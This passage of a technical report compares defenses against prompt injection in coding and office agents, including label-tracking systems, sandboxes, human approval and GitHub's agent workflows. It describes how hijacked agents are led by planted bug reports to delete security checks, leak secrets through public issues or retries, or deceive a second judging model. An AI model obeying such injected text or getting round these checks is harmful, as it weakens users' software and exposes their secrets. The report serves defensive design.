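The second row shows how much label creep lowers success. Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success from 84.3% to 41.9%, and FIDES raised it to only 50.0%. Travel was an exception. The checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's success there, because the travel policies let many tools run in an untrusted context, but GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

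Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded. With checks, none succeeded against any of the agents, after Costa and colleagues had excluded cases they considered misjudged or harmless. However, the researchers knew where the attacks would come from when they chose the labels, and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The maintainer doesn't know this in advance, and if he wrongly marks issue titles as trusted, an injection in a title goes straight into the context.

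One of the successes also shows that a context labelled trusted can lack important information. The task was to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The transactions' subject lines were hidden in variables, so the model looked only at the amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The context stayed trusted throughout and AgentDojo counted the task as completed, although the model had never read the most informative field.

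### Labels that last beyond one request

Suppose the maintainer asks his agent on Monday to collect the week's bug reports, and on Tuesday to fix the one about the empty file. If the agent saves the reports as plain notes, Tuesday's session begins with the stranger's text in a context that the software treats as trusted.

SPA, which Girrens and Wang designed for agents that keep data between requests, stores each result with a label and a description of what the result represents. If an agent stores a report on Monday, the planning model receives only the description on Tuesday. If the model's plan uses the report, the software retrieves it with the label it had on Monday.

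Like CaMeL, SPA plans before any tool runs, but it restricts the plan much more. The model writes one complete plan per request, in a small language with six kinds of step and no arithmetic. A checker then examines the whole plan, including both branches of every condition, so it would catch the leak through a skipped line. If the checker rejects the plan, the request ends, and the model gets no explanation or second attempt. This removes the leak through retries, but it also means that an accidental error ends the request.

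These rules would reject a sensible plan for the bug fix, in which the maintainer has the agent push only if the tests pass. The test result depends on the patch, which depends on the stranger's report, so the decision to push counts as untrusted. SPA also applies one integrity requirement to all of a tool's inputs, so it can't require a trusted branch name while accepting an untrusted patch. The maintainer would have to open the push tool to untrusted data and use his monitor to keep the branch name fixed. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as a future improvement.

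Their results on AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the labels:

| SPA on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The fixed plan alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Adding the labels stopped those four, but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The checker ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted data.

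This comparison probably undervalues the labels. The attacks inject instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels are more useful against an attacker who puts his own account number on an invoice, because the agent can then follow the right plan and still pay the wrong person.

Girrens and Wang also split each task into two to five successive requests. Label checks again reduced the share of completed tasks, from 62.5% to 35.3%. When an earlier request had stored the data that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time. Without label checks, showing stored values to the planning model instead of hiding them raised the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 points, to 65.9%. It also raised the attack rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The researchers consider these attacks a weak test of injections that lie dormant between requests.

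### Measuring the flow from each token

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat a model's output as depending on everything the model read. GIF tries to measure the dependence instead. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. GIF measures how much adding a little random noise to the embeddings of one stretch of the input would change those probabilities. If noise in the stranger's third sentence barely changes the probabilities, little information flows from that sentence to the next token.

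In mathematical terms, let *U* be the noise, with variance *τ*, and let *Y* be the next token. The flow is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much somebody who sees *Y* learns about *U* on average. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that responds to small noise in the same way. Its capacity has a closed formula:

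GIF = ½ log det(Id + *τM*), where *M* = *JᵀWᵀFWJ*

Id is the identity matrix. *J* describes how noise in the embeddings shifts the model's internal state, *W* converts that state into a score for each token, and *F* describes how a change in the scores changes the probabilities. Even this takes a lot of computation for a large model, so in practice the software uses a few random probes to estimate a simpler quantity, the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries.

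Štorek and colleagues call the measure "locally sound", by which they mean that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(*τ*) as *τ* → 0.

The term *o*(*τ*) is an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. For small enough noise, then, GIF doesn't substantially underestimate the flow.

This is a much weaker guarantee than noninterference. Noninterference compares the outputs for two different bug reports, but the theorem compares the outputs for one report and slightly blurred versions of it. An attacker changes the words rather than adding noise, and the theorem doesn't bound the effect of that change. It also covers only one output token at a time, with the rest of the prompt fixed, whereas influence in an agent's session can pass through many outputs. A computer has checked the proof, but Štorek and colleagues state that this doesn't verify any deployed model.

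The formula can also give low scores when a model is almost certain of the next token, because *F* is then close to zero. With only two possible tokens, the entries of *F* have size *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 for an even chance but about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. If a model obeyed an injection with near certainty, the measured flow from the injection could therefore be very small. Ranking the input tokens by score reduces this problem because *F* is the same for all of them, and GIF's tests use rankings.

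Those tests cover six open-weight models. For each run of an agent, the researchers took the 50 input tokens with the most influence on an action and calculated how many of them belonged to the injection or to private data. They then checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent had broken the rules. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

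| Benchmark | What it tests | GIF | Method based on the model's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Injections in office-style tasks | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Injections against agents with tools | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Leaks of private data in a browser | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF separates good runs from bad ones well on the first two benchmarks and moderately on the third. But the calculation uses the benchmarks' record of which tokens were injected or private, and the maintainer wouldn't have that record. In the practical version, GIF selects the most influential passages and another model decides whether to allow the action.

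GIF needs access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial coding agents don't have. Štorek and colleagues therefore tried using a 0.6-billion-parameter substitute to analyse the runs of a model about 200 times larger. The combined measure of precision and recall changed by less than one percentage point. Using a substitute makes GIF more practical, but the theorem then bounds the flow in the substitute rather than in the model that wrote the patch.

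In a bug fix, GIF should find a strong flow from the report to the patch even if the reporter is honest, so a limit on that flow would block good repairs along with bad ones. GIF could be more useful as an aid to review. If the patch removes a length check, GIF might show that the sentence "Files load fine without it" had the most influence on that edit, and the maintainer would know which claim to verify.

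### Office tasks and bug fixes

The maintainer would give something up with any of these systems:

| System | What carries the label | What the maintainer gives up | Push to fix-412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value in a program | Changing the plan after reading the issue | Allowed, with an untrusted patch |
| FIDES | The whole context | Letting the model read the issue | Allowed until the model reads it |
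| SPA | Each value, across requests | Changing the plan, and retries | Allowed only if the tool accepts untrusted data |
| GIF | Pairs of tokens | A fixed rule | Depends on an estimate and a judgement |

It is hard to say how much that would hinder him, because none of the results above comes from repairing software. The figures for CaMeL, FIDES and SPA come from AgentDojo's office-style tasks. The benchmark closest to repository work is AgentDAM, which includes browser tasks on GitLab, a site for hosting code. But it tests for leaks of private data, and the published scores combine GitLab with Reddit and a shopping site.

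Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo's tasks suggests that repairs would be harder. They call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data turns out to be. Sending somebody the three latest emails is such a task. Their percentages work out as follows:

| Kind of task | Number of 97 |
|---|---|
| Data independent, and no model needs to read the data | 26 |
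| Data independent, but an isolated model must read the data | 51 |
| Data dependent | 20 |

So a planner can choose the tool calls for about four fifths of AgentDojo's tasks without seeing any untrusted data. Many of FIDES's failures were on banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A bug report with steps for reproducing a crash is very similar to such a file. Different bugs need different searches, edits and tests, so nearly every repair by an ordinary agent is data dependent.

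The repair experiments with split agents are therefore a better guide. Hu and colleagues' acting model fixed no bugs when it received nothing from the report. A FIDES agent that left the description in its variable and asked no questions about it would be in the same position, however capable its model.

The maintainer can give the agent unrelated work, such as fixing the typo in the manual, in new sessions where it reads no issues. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that resetting an agent's context is secure but discards what the agent has learned, which is a small loss for work like this. The maintainer still has to decide what may leave the session where the agent reads issue 412.

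## Who may release labelled data in an agent

Fixing issue 412 requires an exception to the label rules, because a good patch depends on what a stranger wrote. HiStar's wrap program could make its exception without any judgement, because it gave the scanner's result to a user who already had a right to the files. An agent's exceptions require judgement, and designs differ in where they place it. A FIDES policy can accept very short answers, while GIF leaves the decision to a second model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a developer set the permitted flows through a programming language's types. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a revision of the LLMbda calculus paper, describes an explicit endorsement step. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) has a person approve individual exceptions.

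| Design | Who decides | What gets out | What the stranger can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The author of the policy, in advance | A yes/no answer or a choice from a list | The answer |
| GIF | A second model, for each action | The action | The passages that this model reads |
| Language-Based Agent Control | The developer of the tools, in advance | A labelled value, to tools that accept it | The value |
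| LLMbda calculus | The programmer who writes `endorse` | One value, with a more trusted label | The value |
| Agent libOS | A person, for each release | One payload, once, to one recipient | The payload |

The stranger can influence the released content in every row, and a repair depends on that influence. The designs differ more in whether his text also reaches whoever decides on the release. A policy author decides before the stranger has written anything, whereas a second model or a person decides afterwards, while looking at material he may have written to influence them.

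### Answers too short to hold an instruction

When FIDES queries an isolated model about hidden data, the planner can specify the answer's type, such as yes/no. Constrained decoding then blocks any token that doesn't fit that type as the model writes, so even a hijacked model can answer a yes/no question only with yes or no. Costa and colleagues include the type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes/no answer for a consequential action but refuse untrusted free text.

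The most information an answer can carry is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of possible answers:

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| One of eight options | 8 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| 200 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits |

Three bits are too few to spell out an instruction, but the limit only restricts how many outcomes the stranger can choose between, and any one of them may be bad. Costa and colleagues suggest that an assistant could pick its next task from a list such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. With three options, a hostile sender has less than 1.6 bits of influence, which is still enough to make the assistant choose to forward an email.

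A single bit can be just as harmful. Suppose the maintainer's agent asks whether the length check causes the crash and plans to delete the check if the answer is yes. One false bug report is then enough to get the agent to delete it. A single bit can also reveal a secret useful to an attacker, such as whether the company's private configuration file turns off encryption.

Several short answers can also carry more information than one, but FIDES's labels don't record how many have been given. When FIDES combines two labels, it takes the less restricted of the two types, so two yes/no labels combine into another yes/no label. After thirty such answers, the context could hold 30 bits chosen by the stranger, enough to select one of about a billion outcomes, and still have the same label as after the first answer. The maintainer's monitor would need its own counter to keep track of the answers.

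Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore don't show how many more tasks this exception would allow, or how often attackers could exploit it.

### A second model that allows or denies

For each action that an agent proposes, GIF's practical version highlights the one to three passages that most influenced it, without using fixed limits. Another model receives these passages with the user's request and the proposed action, and answers "allow" or "deny". Štorek and colleagues call this model a declassifier, although for injections its job is endorsement.

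Errors can enter at both steps. GIF's ranking separated harmful runs from harmless ones less well on the privacy benchmark AgentDAM than on the two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB. Even with the benchmarks' own record of the injected and private text, its average precision (roughly the share of flagged runs that really broke the rules, averaged over possible thresholds) was 0.44 on AgentDAM, compared with 0.70 on AgentDojo and 0.93 on MSB. At a typical threshold, more than half of the alarms on AgentDAM would be false.

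For the second step, Štorek and colleagues compared each deciding model's score when it saw only the highlighted passages with its score when it read the entire run. The first score was between 0.97 and 1.22 times the second. On the two injection benchmarks, showing one passage also cut token use by 63–73%. The weakest model, Qwen 3 8B, gained most, presumably because it no longer had to find the important sentence among thousands of harmless ones.

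A ratio near 1 means that shortening the evidence lost little, but the full-run judge also makes mistakes. If that judge caught 80% of violations, a ratio of 0.97 would still leave more than a fifth undetected. The benchmarks' verdicts are imperfect too. In one run, the agent sent an email with the wrong contents to the attacker's address, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into that address to the injection, which seems a better description of what happened.

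For the maintainer, the main weakness is that the deciding model reads the stranger's words. A report could contain a sentence meant for that model, such as "The maintainers agreed to drop this check in the last release." The attacks in these benchmarks were aimed at the agent, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who writes for both models. GIF's second model would be safer as a filter before human review, where it could only stop a patch or pass it on to the maintainer.

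### Subagents that keep some tools

Willison's pattern protects the acting model by taking all tools away from the model that reads untrusted text. Zhou and colleagues let the reading model keep any tools that would be harmless even if the text's author controlled them.

Their agents write short programs in Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows what data it takes and returns and what it may do to the outside world. A program that should only compute a number can't delete a file, because deleting a file would give it a different type. The compiler checks each program before it runs. If the program doesn't fit the type the developer asked for, the model receives the error message and tries again.

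Types can also record where data came from. In one example, a developer wants bibliography entries to come only from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Only one function can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and it fetches the entry from DBLP. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of that type. The model can sort and filter entries, but it can't add one it made up. In a test with 100 topics, an agent built this way produced no false citations out of 925, while an ordinary agent with a search tool produced 19 out of 1,002.

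For information flow, Zhou and colleagues reuse LIO, an older Haskell library that gives each running computation a current label. For issue 412, the steps could look like this:

1. The outer agent, which has read only the maintainer's request, starts a subagent in an isolated block.
2. The subagent reads the issue, and LIO marks its computation as influenced by a stranger.
3. Before each later tool call, LIO compares this label with what the tool requires. The subagent can still search the code and run tests in a scratch container, but it can't push to the main branch.
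4. The subagent returns a patch as a sealed, labelled value. The outer agent's own label doesn't change unless it opens the value.
5. The outer agent passes the sealed patch to a tool that accepts untrusted patches for the branch fix-412.

In one set of experiments, a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source, which neatly addresses the confused deputy problem. On a public hosting site, any stranger may comment on an issue and propose a patch from their own copy of the repository. A subagent that has read a stranger's report could therefore keep those two powers without giving the stranger any new ones.

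Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the compiler guarantees for ordinary programs still holds when those programs call models. This applies to every program the compiler accepts, whoever wrote it. The proof requires the entire application, including the agent's loop, to be written in the language, and it doesn't show that the policy is right. LIO does its checks at run time, so the compiler guarantees only that a program can't bypass them.

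The team tested its implementation, ELBA, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. With policies on and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. ELBA's advantage therefore appears mostly when the policies are on. ELBA also took about three times as long to run.

Ordinary injections couldn't test the policies, because the models resisted all 105 attacks even without them. Zhou and colleagues therefore forced the compromise. Whenever a subagent received an injected text, their software removed its real task and left only the attacker's instructions. They ran the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times:

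| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 of 735 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 of 735 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 of 735 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

(AgentDojo scored 29 of the runs with policies on as successful attacks, because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues checked each one and found no violation.)

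This is a better test than most in the field because it measures whether the policies contain a subagent that is already compromised, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. The policies contained every compromised subagent, but they reduced the number of completed tasks by a third to almost half. However, the attacker's goals were the ones in AgentDojo, and the policies would let a subtly harmful patch leave the subagent as a sealed value.

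### What the LLMbda calculus proves

FIDES's guarantee, explicit secrecy, doesn't cover secrets that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose an agent has read the registry secret and holds two public notes in variables. It sends the first note if the secret begins with "a" and the second otherwise. FIDES's confidentiality policy, as Costa and colleagues state it, is based on the label of the data being sent. Both notes are public, so the policy allows the message, and anyone who receives it learns something about the secret.

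In the LLMbda calculus, the result of a choice carries the label of whatever the choice depended on. If a program uses a secret to select a note, the selected note becomes secret, whichever one it is, and a tool that posts in public can refuse it. This holds even if the program asks about the secret in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, because the answer it keeps is still secret.

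The noninterference that Garby and colleagues prove for every program in the language is probabilistic. For a program that always finishes, and two secrets *s₁* and *s₂*, every output *o* that an outsider can see is equally likely:

*P*(*o* | *s₁*) = *P*(*o* | *s₂*)

A second theorem connects the mathematics to the interpreter that calls the model, so the proof applies to the working software as well as a description of it.

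The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Data must have the right labels when it enters the program. A model's reply must depend only on the conversation that the program sent, so a service that remembered earlier conversations could break the guarantee. The proof also covers only code written in the calculus. That includes a retry loop written in the calculus, but not an outside script that restarts failed runs. Such a script could bring back the slow leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

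A bug fix still needs an exception, and `endorse` makes it visible in the program text. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES's short answers because someone inspecting a run can't tell an intended exception from a leak. With `endorse`, a reviewer can search for every place where untrusted data gains trust, just as they can search for `declassify` in Jif.

Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing data leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Suppose a patch is untrusted, and also secret because the agent saw the company's file while writing it. The maintainer reads the patch, finds it correct and endorses it. The patch is now trusted, but it's still secret and can't go into a public branch. A maintainer checking whether code is correct can easily forget to check whether it may be public.

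### One payload, one recipient, once

Agent libOS is a runtime that sits between an agent and everything the agent can affect. The operator lists the permitted destinations and how sensitive the data sent to each may be, and the model can't change the list. For some destinations, the operator can let the agent send more sensitive data only if a person approves it.

Suppose the agent asks to send the company a test log that quotes its private file, and the maintainer approves the request. Zhang's runtime ties that approval to a fingerprint of the log, the recipient, the versions of the files behind it, their labels, the current task and a deadline. It checks these again immediately before sending. The approval no longer applies if even one character of the log has changed. An injected instruction also can't use it to post the log in a public issue. The approval can be used only once. If the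 system crashes and can't determine whether the log went out, the runtime treats the approval as used and doesn't resend the log.

The log keeps its labels afterwards, so the next message that quotes it needs a new approval. Approving a release of secrets also can't make untrusted data trusted. The design permits a transfer only if

(the destination is cleared **or** a person has released this payload) **and** the data meets the operation's integrity requirement.

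Raising an object's integrity requires a separate permission for that object, which the operator has to grant deliberately. The built-in tools offered to the model can't request the change.

In 33 scripted tasks, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. In the main test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and completed their work. Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, and Zhang presents the results as a description of one configuration. The results also concern only the runtime's checks. The design assumes that the person who approves can be trusted, so it does not prevent failures caused by careless approval.

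### How much a human approval is worth

Exact binding ensures that the approved text is the text that leaves, but not that anybody understood it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a typical request from Claude Code, a single line that enters a deeply nested directory, doubles a timeout in a configuration file, and runs a Python script whose output goes to a log. Someone who approves it may have read the line but probably hasn't read the script.

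Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests stop reading them (confirmation fatigue), and that attackers can deceive the person directly. They give no figures for either problem, and Zhou and colleagues don't measure how carefully people read requests. This is a large gap in the case for human approval, because the protection depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer misses something.

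When an agent is easy to mislead, the library's security depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer misses a harmful patch. In the test of misleading bug reports described earlier, 13 of 14 reports meant to undo a security fix succeeded against the repair agent. If a reviewer then missed one harmful patch in ten, roughly 9% of such reports would still get through. If he missed one in a hundred, roughly 0.9% would.

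The maintainer could estimate his own miss rate by having a colleague slip patches with a weakened check into his queue. Even if he caught 30 out of 30 planted patches, his true miss rate could still be almost 10%, and he would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that it was below 1%. He would probably also read more carefully while he knew the test was running.

Reducing the number of approvals is likely to help more. Zhou and colleagues repeat other researchers' argument that strict label checks are useful here even if they reject many harmless actions. Actions that pass need no approval, so the person reviews only the rest. For the maintainer, test runs and code searches could proceed without approval, which would save his attention for the merge.

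### Releasing one patch

Suppose the agent has finished its work on issue 412 and the monitor shows the maintainer this change:

```
 def parse(text):
+    if not text:
+        return {}
     check_length(text)
     return read_settings(text)
```

An agent misled by the report might have produced this one instead:

```
 def parse(text):
-    check_length(text)
+    if not text:
+        return {}
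     return read_settings(text)
```

Both stop the crash, and both pass a new test with an empty file. If no existing test tries a file that is too long, the whole test suite passes either way, and the maintainer has to notice one deleted line. He approves the first version, and the monitor records the endorsement:

| Part of the endorsement | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | The hash of this patch |
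| Starting point | The commit of the main branch that he compared it with |
| Destination | The main branch of this library |
| Change of label | From untrusted to trusted, for this patch only |
| Use | Once, before the end of the day |

The maintainer vouches only that applying this exact patch to this exact commit makes the parser return no settings for an empty file and doesn't weaken anything else the library's users rely on. He doesn't vouch for the stranger's report, the agent's explanation of the patch, or other files from the same session. If the session never had access to a secret, he doesn't need to vouch for confidentiality, because the labels already show that the patch can't contain one.

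The starting point matters because code that was safe yesterday may be dangerous when combined with today's changes. If someone has since merged a change that turns off authentication when the settings are empty, the same two added lines would create a vulnerability. Before each modification, the Git tools in Agent libOS check that the repository still matches the state the agent last read, and they reject the modification if it doesn't. The maintainer's monitor could do the same and return the change to him for another review.

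The other designs could enforce the endorsement differently. In Haskell, the merge function could accept only a value of the type `Reviewed Patch`, which only the review screen can create, just as only DBLP can supply a trusted bibliography entry. In the LLMbda calculus, a single `endorse` would follow the review. Under Agent libOS, the maintainer would need the separate permission to relabel that one patch, because releasing it to the repository can't raise its integrity. Each design can guarantee that no patch reaches the main branch without the maintainer's approval, but not that he notices the deleted line when he reads the patch.

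## Separation in coding agents that have shipped

The maintainer could build such a system himself, but GitHub now runs much of it as a service. GitHub Agentic Workflows starts a coding agent on GitHub's machines in response to repository events, such as a new issue, and gives the agent no write access. Anthropic's Claude Code can run on the maintainer's own laptop, next to his files and keys, so his protection depends on a sandbox and approval requests.

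### A read-only agent

A workflow file contains instructions in English and a header that lists the agent's tools, network access and permitted outputs. A compiler turns this file into jobs for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), programs in an Actions job normally share one trust domain, so a hijacked agent could read every secret in the job. GitHub therefore designed the agent workflow system assuming that an agent will misuse whatever it can reach.

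The agent's job is indeed read-only, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to call tools.) For every compiled workflow, the draft requires that

permissions(agent job) ∩ {all write permissions} = ∅,

and a script checks the compiled files for violations. A separate job performs the writes after the agent has exited. The credentials are in three places:

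| Credential | Where it is | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the model | A proxy in another container | Send requests to the model |
| Token for reading GitHub | A container behind the tool gateway | Read what the gateway lets through |
| Token for writing to GitHub | A later job | Nothing while it runs |

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the proxy isn't meant to stop other code in the agent's container from using the model. The agent is in the same position as OpenSSH's child process, which can use the host key but can't copy it.

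### Issue 412 becomes a pull request

Suppose the maintainer has a workflow that repairs reported bugs, and issue 412 has passed the filter described below. The repair then goes through these steps:

1. The agent fetches the issue through the gateway, edits the parser, runs the tests in its container and commits the change locally.
2. It calls a tool named `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. The tool's server checks the format and adds one line to a file. As GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains, the agent gets back an identifier for the queued request, since no pull request exists yet.
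3. When the agent has finished, other software exports its commits as a patch, masks known secrets in the logs and output files, and stores the results.
4. A detection job gives the patch, the agent's output and the original instructions to another run of a model, which has no write permission. It answers pass or fail, and a fail ends the workflow.
5. The writing job checks the request, including the number of pull requests (one by default), the target repository and any links in the text.
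6. It applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request.

Unless the workflow's author has changed the defaults, the writing job also rejects patches that contain more than 100 files, exceed 1,024 kilobytes or touch protected files. The protected files include dependency lists, build scripts under `.github/` and instruction files for agents, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. The agent can't turn the draft into an ordinary pull request, because only the workflow's author can change that setting.

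The result is close to the maintainer's own request table, except that GitHub's writing job starts only after the agent has exited. The maintainer's monitor answers each request while the agent is running, so a hijacked agent can learn from refusals and try again. GitHub's design prevents this, but it also means an honest agent can't correct a patch that the writing job has refused.

GitHub's version also lacks his rule that tests must pass before the push. By default, a pull request from the service doesn't start the repository's automatic tests. According to GitHub's *Triggering CI*, this is to prevent one automated event from setting off others, but the default also keeps build scripts from running unreviewed code with secrets available. To make the tests run automatically, the maintainer has to create another token with write access and store it as a secret.

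The diagram in GitHub's specification shows the server that records the agent's requests as having no access to GitHub. But according to the list of threats in the same document, the server holds a GitHub token and runs Git commands in the directory where it finds the repository. It has to find the right copy in a workspace that the agent can change, so an agent could plant a directory whose settings name another repository or tell Git to start a program. To prevent this, the server first checks a list of declared directories, and it reads the settings with a command that doesn't run anything.

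The patch that deletes the length check would pass all the fixed rules, because it is a small edit to an ordinary file. Only the detection model or the maintainer could catch it. The stranger can try to deceive the detection model through the patch, but that model has the safer role suggested earlier for GIF's second model, because approving a patch only sends it on for review.

### Labels at the gateway

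GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the filter on the agent's reading. It is built on decentralised information-flow control, the approach of Jif and HiStar, and GitHub Next names FIDES as a similar project. Each issue, comment and pull request gets a level of integrity:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and anything already in the default branch |
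| approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, text by trusted bots, and everything in a private repository |
| unapproved | Text by other people who have contributed, including first-time contributors |
| none | Text by everyone else |

The gateway removes items below the workflow's minimum before the model receives them. According to GitHub, the minimum for a public repository is "approved" unless the owner chooses another, and the service applies no filter to a private repository. Under the public default, an agent working for the maintainer does not receive issue 412 if a stranger wrote it.

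GitHub labels each issue and comment by its author, which answers the earlier question about the unit of isolation in a repository. An attacker's comment below an honest report isn't let in just because the report is. However, the account that posts a text may not have written all of it. Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to dependencies, is on the trusted list, and its pull requests often quote release notes written by the developers of those dependencies.

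To let the agent read the report, the maintainer can name an approval label in the workflow's header and attach it to the issue. This raises the issue to "approved", which endorses the stranger's whole text before any model has read it. The maintainer should read the raw text first, because web pages don't display HTML comments, and in GitHub's example of how the service cleans incoming text, such a comment loses its angle brackets but keeps its words. The documented rule also depends on whether the issue has the label and doesn't mention a particular version of the text, so if the reporter edits the issue after the maintainer labels it, the endorsement presumably covers the new words too. Agent libOS avoids that problem by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the content.

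A workflow can also count emoji reactions as endorsements if its author turns this on. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator then raises a comment to "approved", as GitHub's *Example* explains. This makes endorsement very easy, but people also use a thumbs-up to say thank you, and a reaction meant only as thanks still changes what the agent reads.

Documentation on pkg.go.dev for the gateway's code lists three modes. Strict mode blocks any access that breaks the label rules. Filter mode removes forbidden items from a result and returns the rest, which matches GitHub's description of the service. Propagate mode allows the read and changes the agent's labels instead:

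new secrecy = agent's secrecy ∪ data's secrecy

new integrity = agent's integrity ∩ data's integrity

If the agent starts with the integrity tag *approved* and reads a report with no tags, the intersection is empty, and the agent can no longer write to anything that requires *approved*. This is the whole-context rule from the first section. The gateway can therefore keep one pair of labels for each agent, but it can't track labels through the model. I haven't checked whether Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps labels of any kind. Microsoft recommends labelling the data that agents read, but that doesn't show that any product does it.

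Filter mode avoids label creep more bluntly than FIDES, because it removes the text without giving the model a variable in its place. This works well for an agent that refactors merged code, but not for a repair agent, which needs the report.

The service also keeps labels on what an agent saves between runs, and stores notes from each integrity level in a separate branch of memory. A run that reads only merged code can't read notes from an earlier run that read strangers' comments, although a run that reads strangers' comments may use notes from one that read only merged code.

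Confidentiality came later. GitHub Next wrote that the service tracked secrecy labels but didn't yet act on them. In April 2026, GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) documented rules for which secrecy labels an output accepts. If a workflow could read all repositories, its output accepted every label, so the check blocked nothing for the agents that could read the most. By October, GitHub's specification included a default rule against moving data from private repositories to public places. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack, published in the meantime, that showed the need for such a rule. The attack used a public issue to steer a workflow that could read private repositories and comment in public.

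### Claude Code on a laptop

Codex can run inside GitHub's service, where the proxy holds its key. Codex's own file and network limits, approval rules and defaults were not checked for this report, so the comparison here is only with Claude Code.

Claude Code has two controls that are easy to confuse. A support page from the University of Vermont, updated in August 2026, separates them:

| | Permission rules | Sandbox |
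|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The built-in file tools, and every other tool before it runs | Shell commands and all the programs they start |
| What enforces them | Claude Code itself | The operating system's kernel |
| Can the user loosen them? | Not where an administrator has set a ban | Yes, because permission to read a path overrides a ban |

Suppose the maintainer's registry secret is in a file. If he bans that file only in the sandbox, a test script can't open it, but Claude Code's built-in Read tool still can, because the sandbox doesn't govern that tool. If he bans it only in the permission rules, the Read tool can't open it, but a script may still be able to. Claude Code checks a command before it runs, and a harmless-looking command can start a script that opens the file later. He needs both bans. Neither protects a secret in an environment variable, where he had left his.

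The sandbox limits network access as well as file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that each limit depends on the other. A hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys if network access were unrestricted, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Even when the agent can reach only approved hosts, it could leak data through one that accepts public posts. For example, an agent allowed to connect to GitHub with the maintainer's token could put a secret in a public issue.

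The user turns on Claude Code's sandbox with a command, according to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a guide by the consultancy Develeap. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids this, according to the unofficial Claude Almanac. OpenSSH also used to continue without its sandbox in this situation, but stopped in version 10.4. The maintainer should change the setting so that Claude Code doesn't run commands unsandboxed, because a warning is easy to miss in a long session and he will probably grant more freedom to an agent he believes is confined.

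The main difference from GitHub's service is where the credentials are. There, the workflow's configuration determines which container receives each token. On a laptop, the keys are already present, and the maintainer has to remember each one that the agent shouldn't reach.

Develeap also reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. At that rate, a developer who had been answering 50 prompts a day would answer 8. There are fewer prompts because a command that can't reach outside the sandbox doesn't need approval. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining requests more carefully or what share of the harmful requests is among them.

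### Why restrictions get in the way

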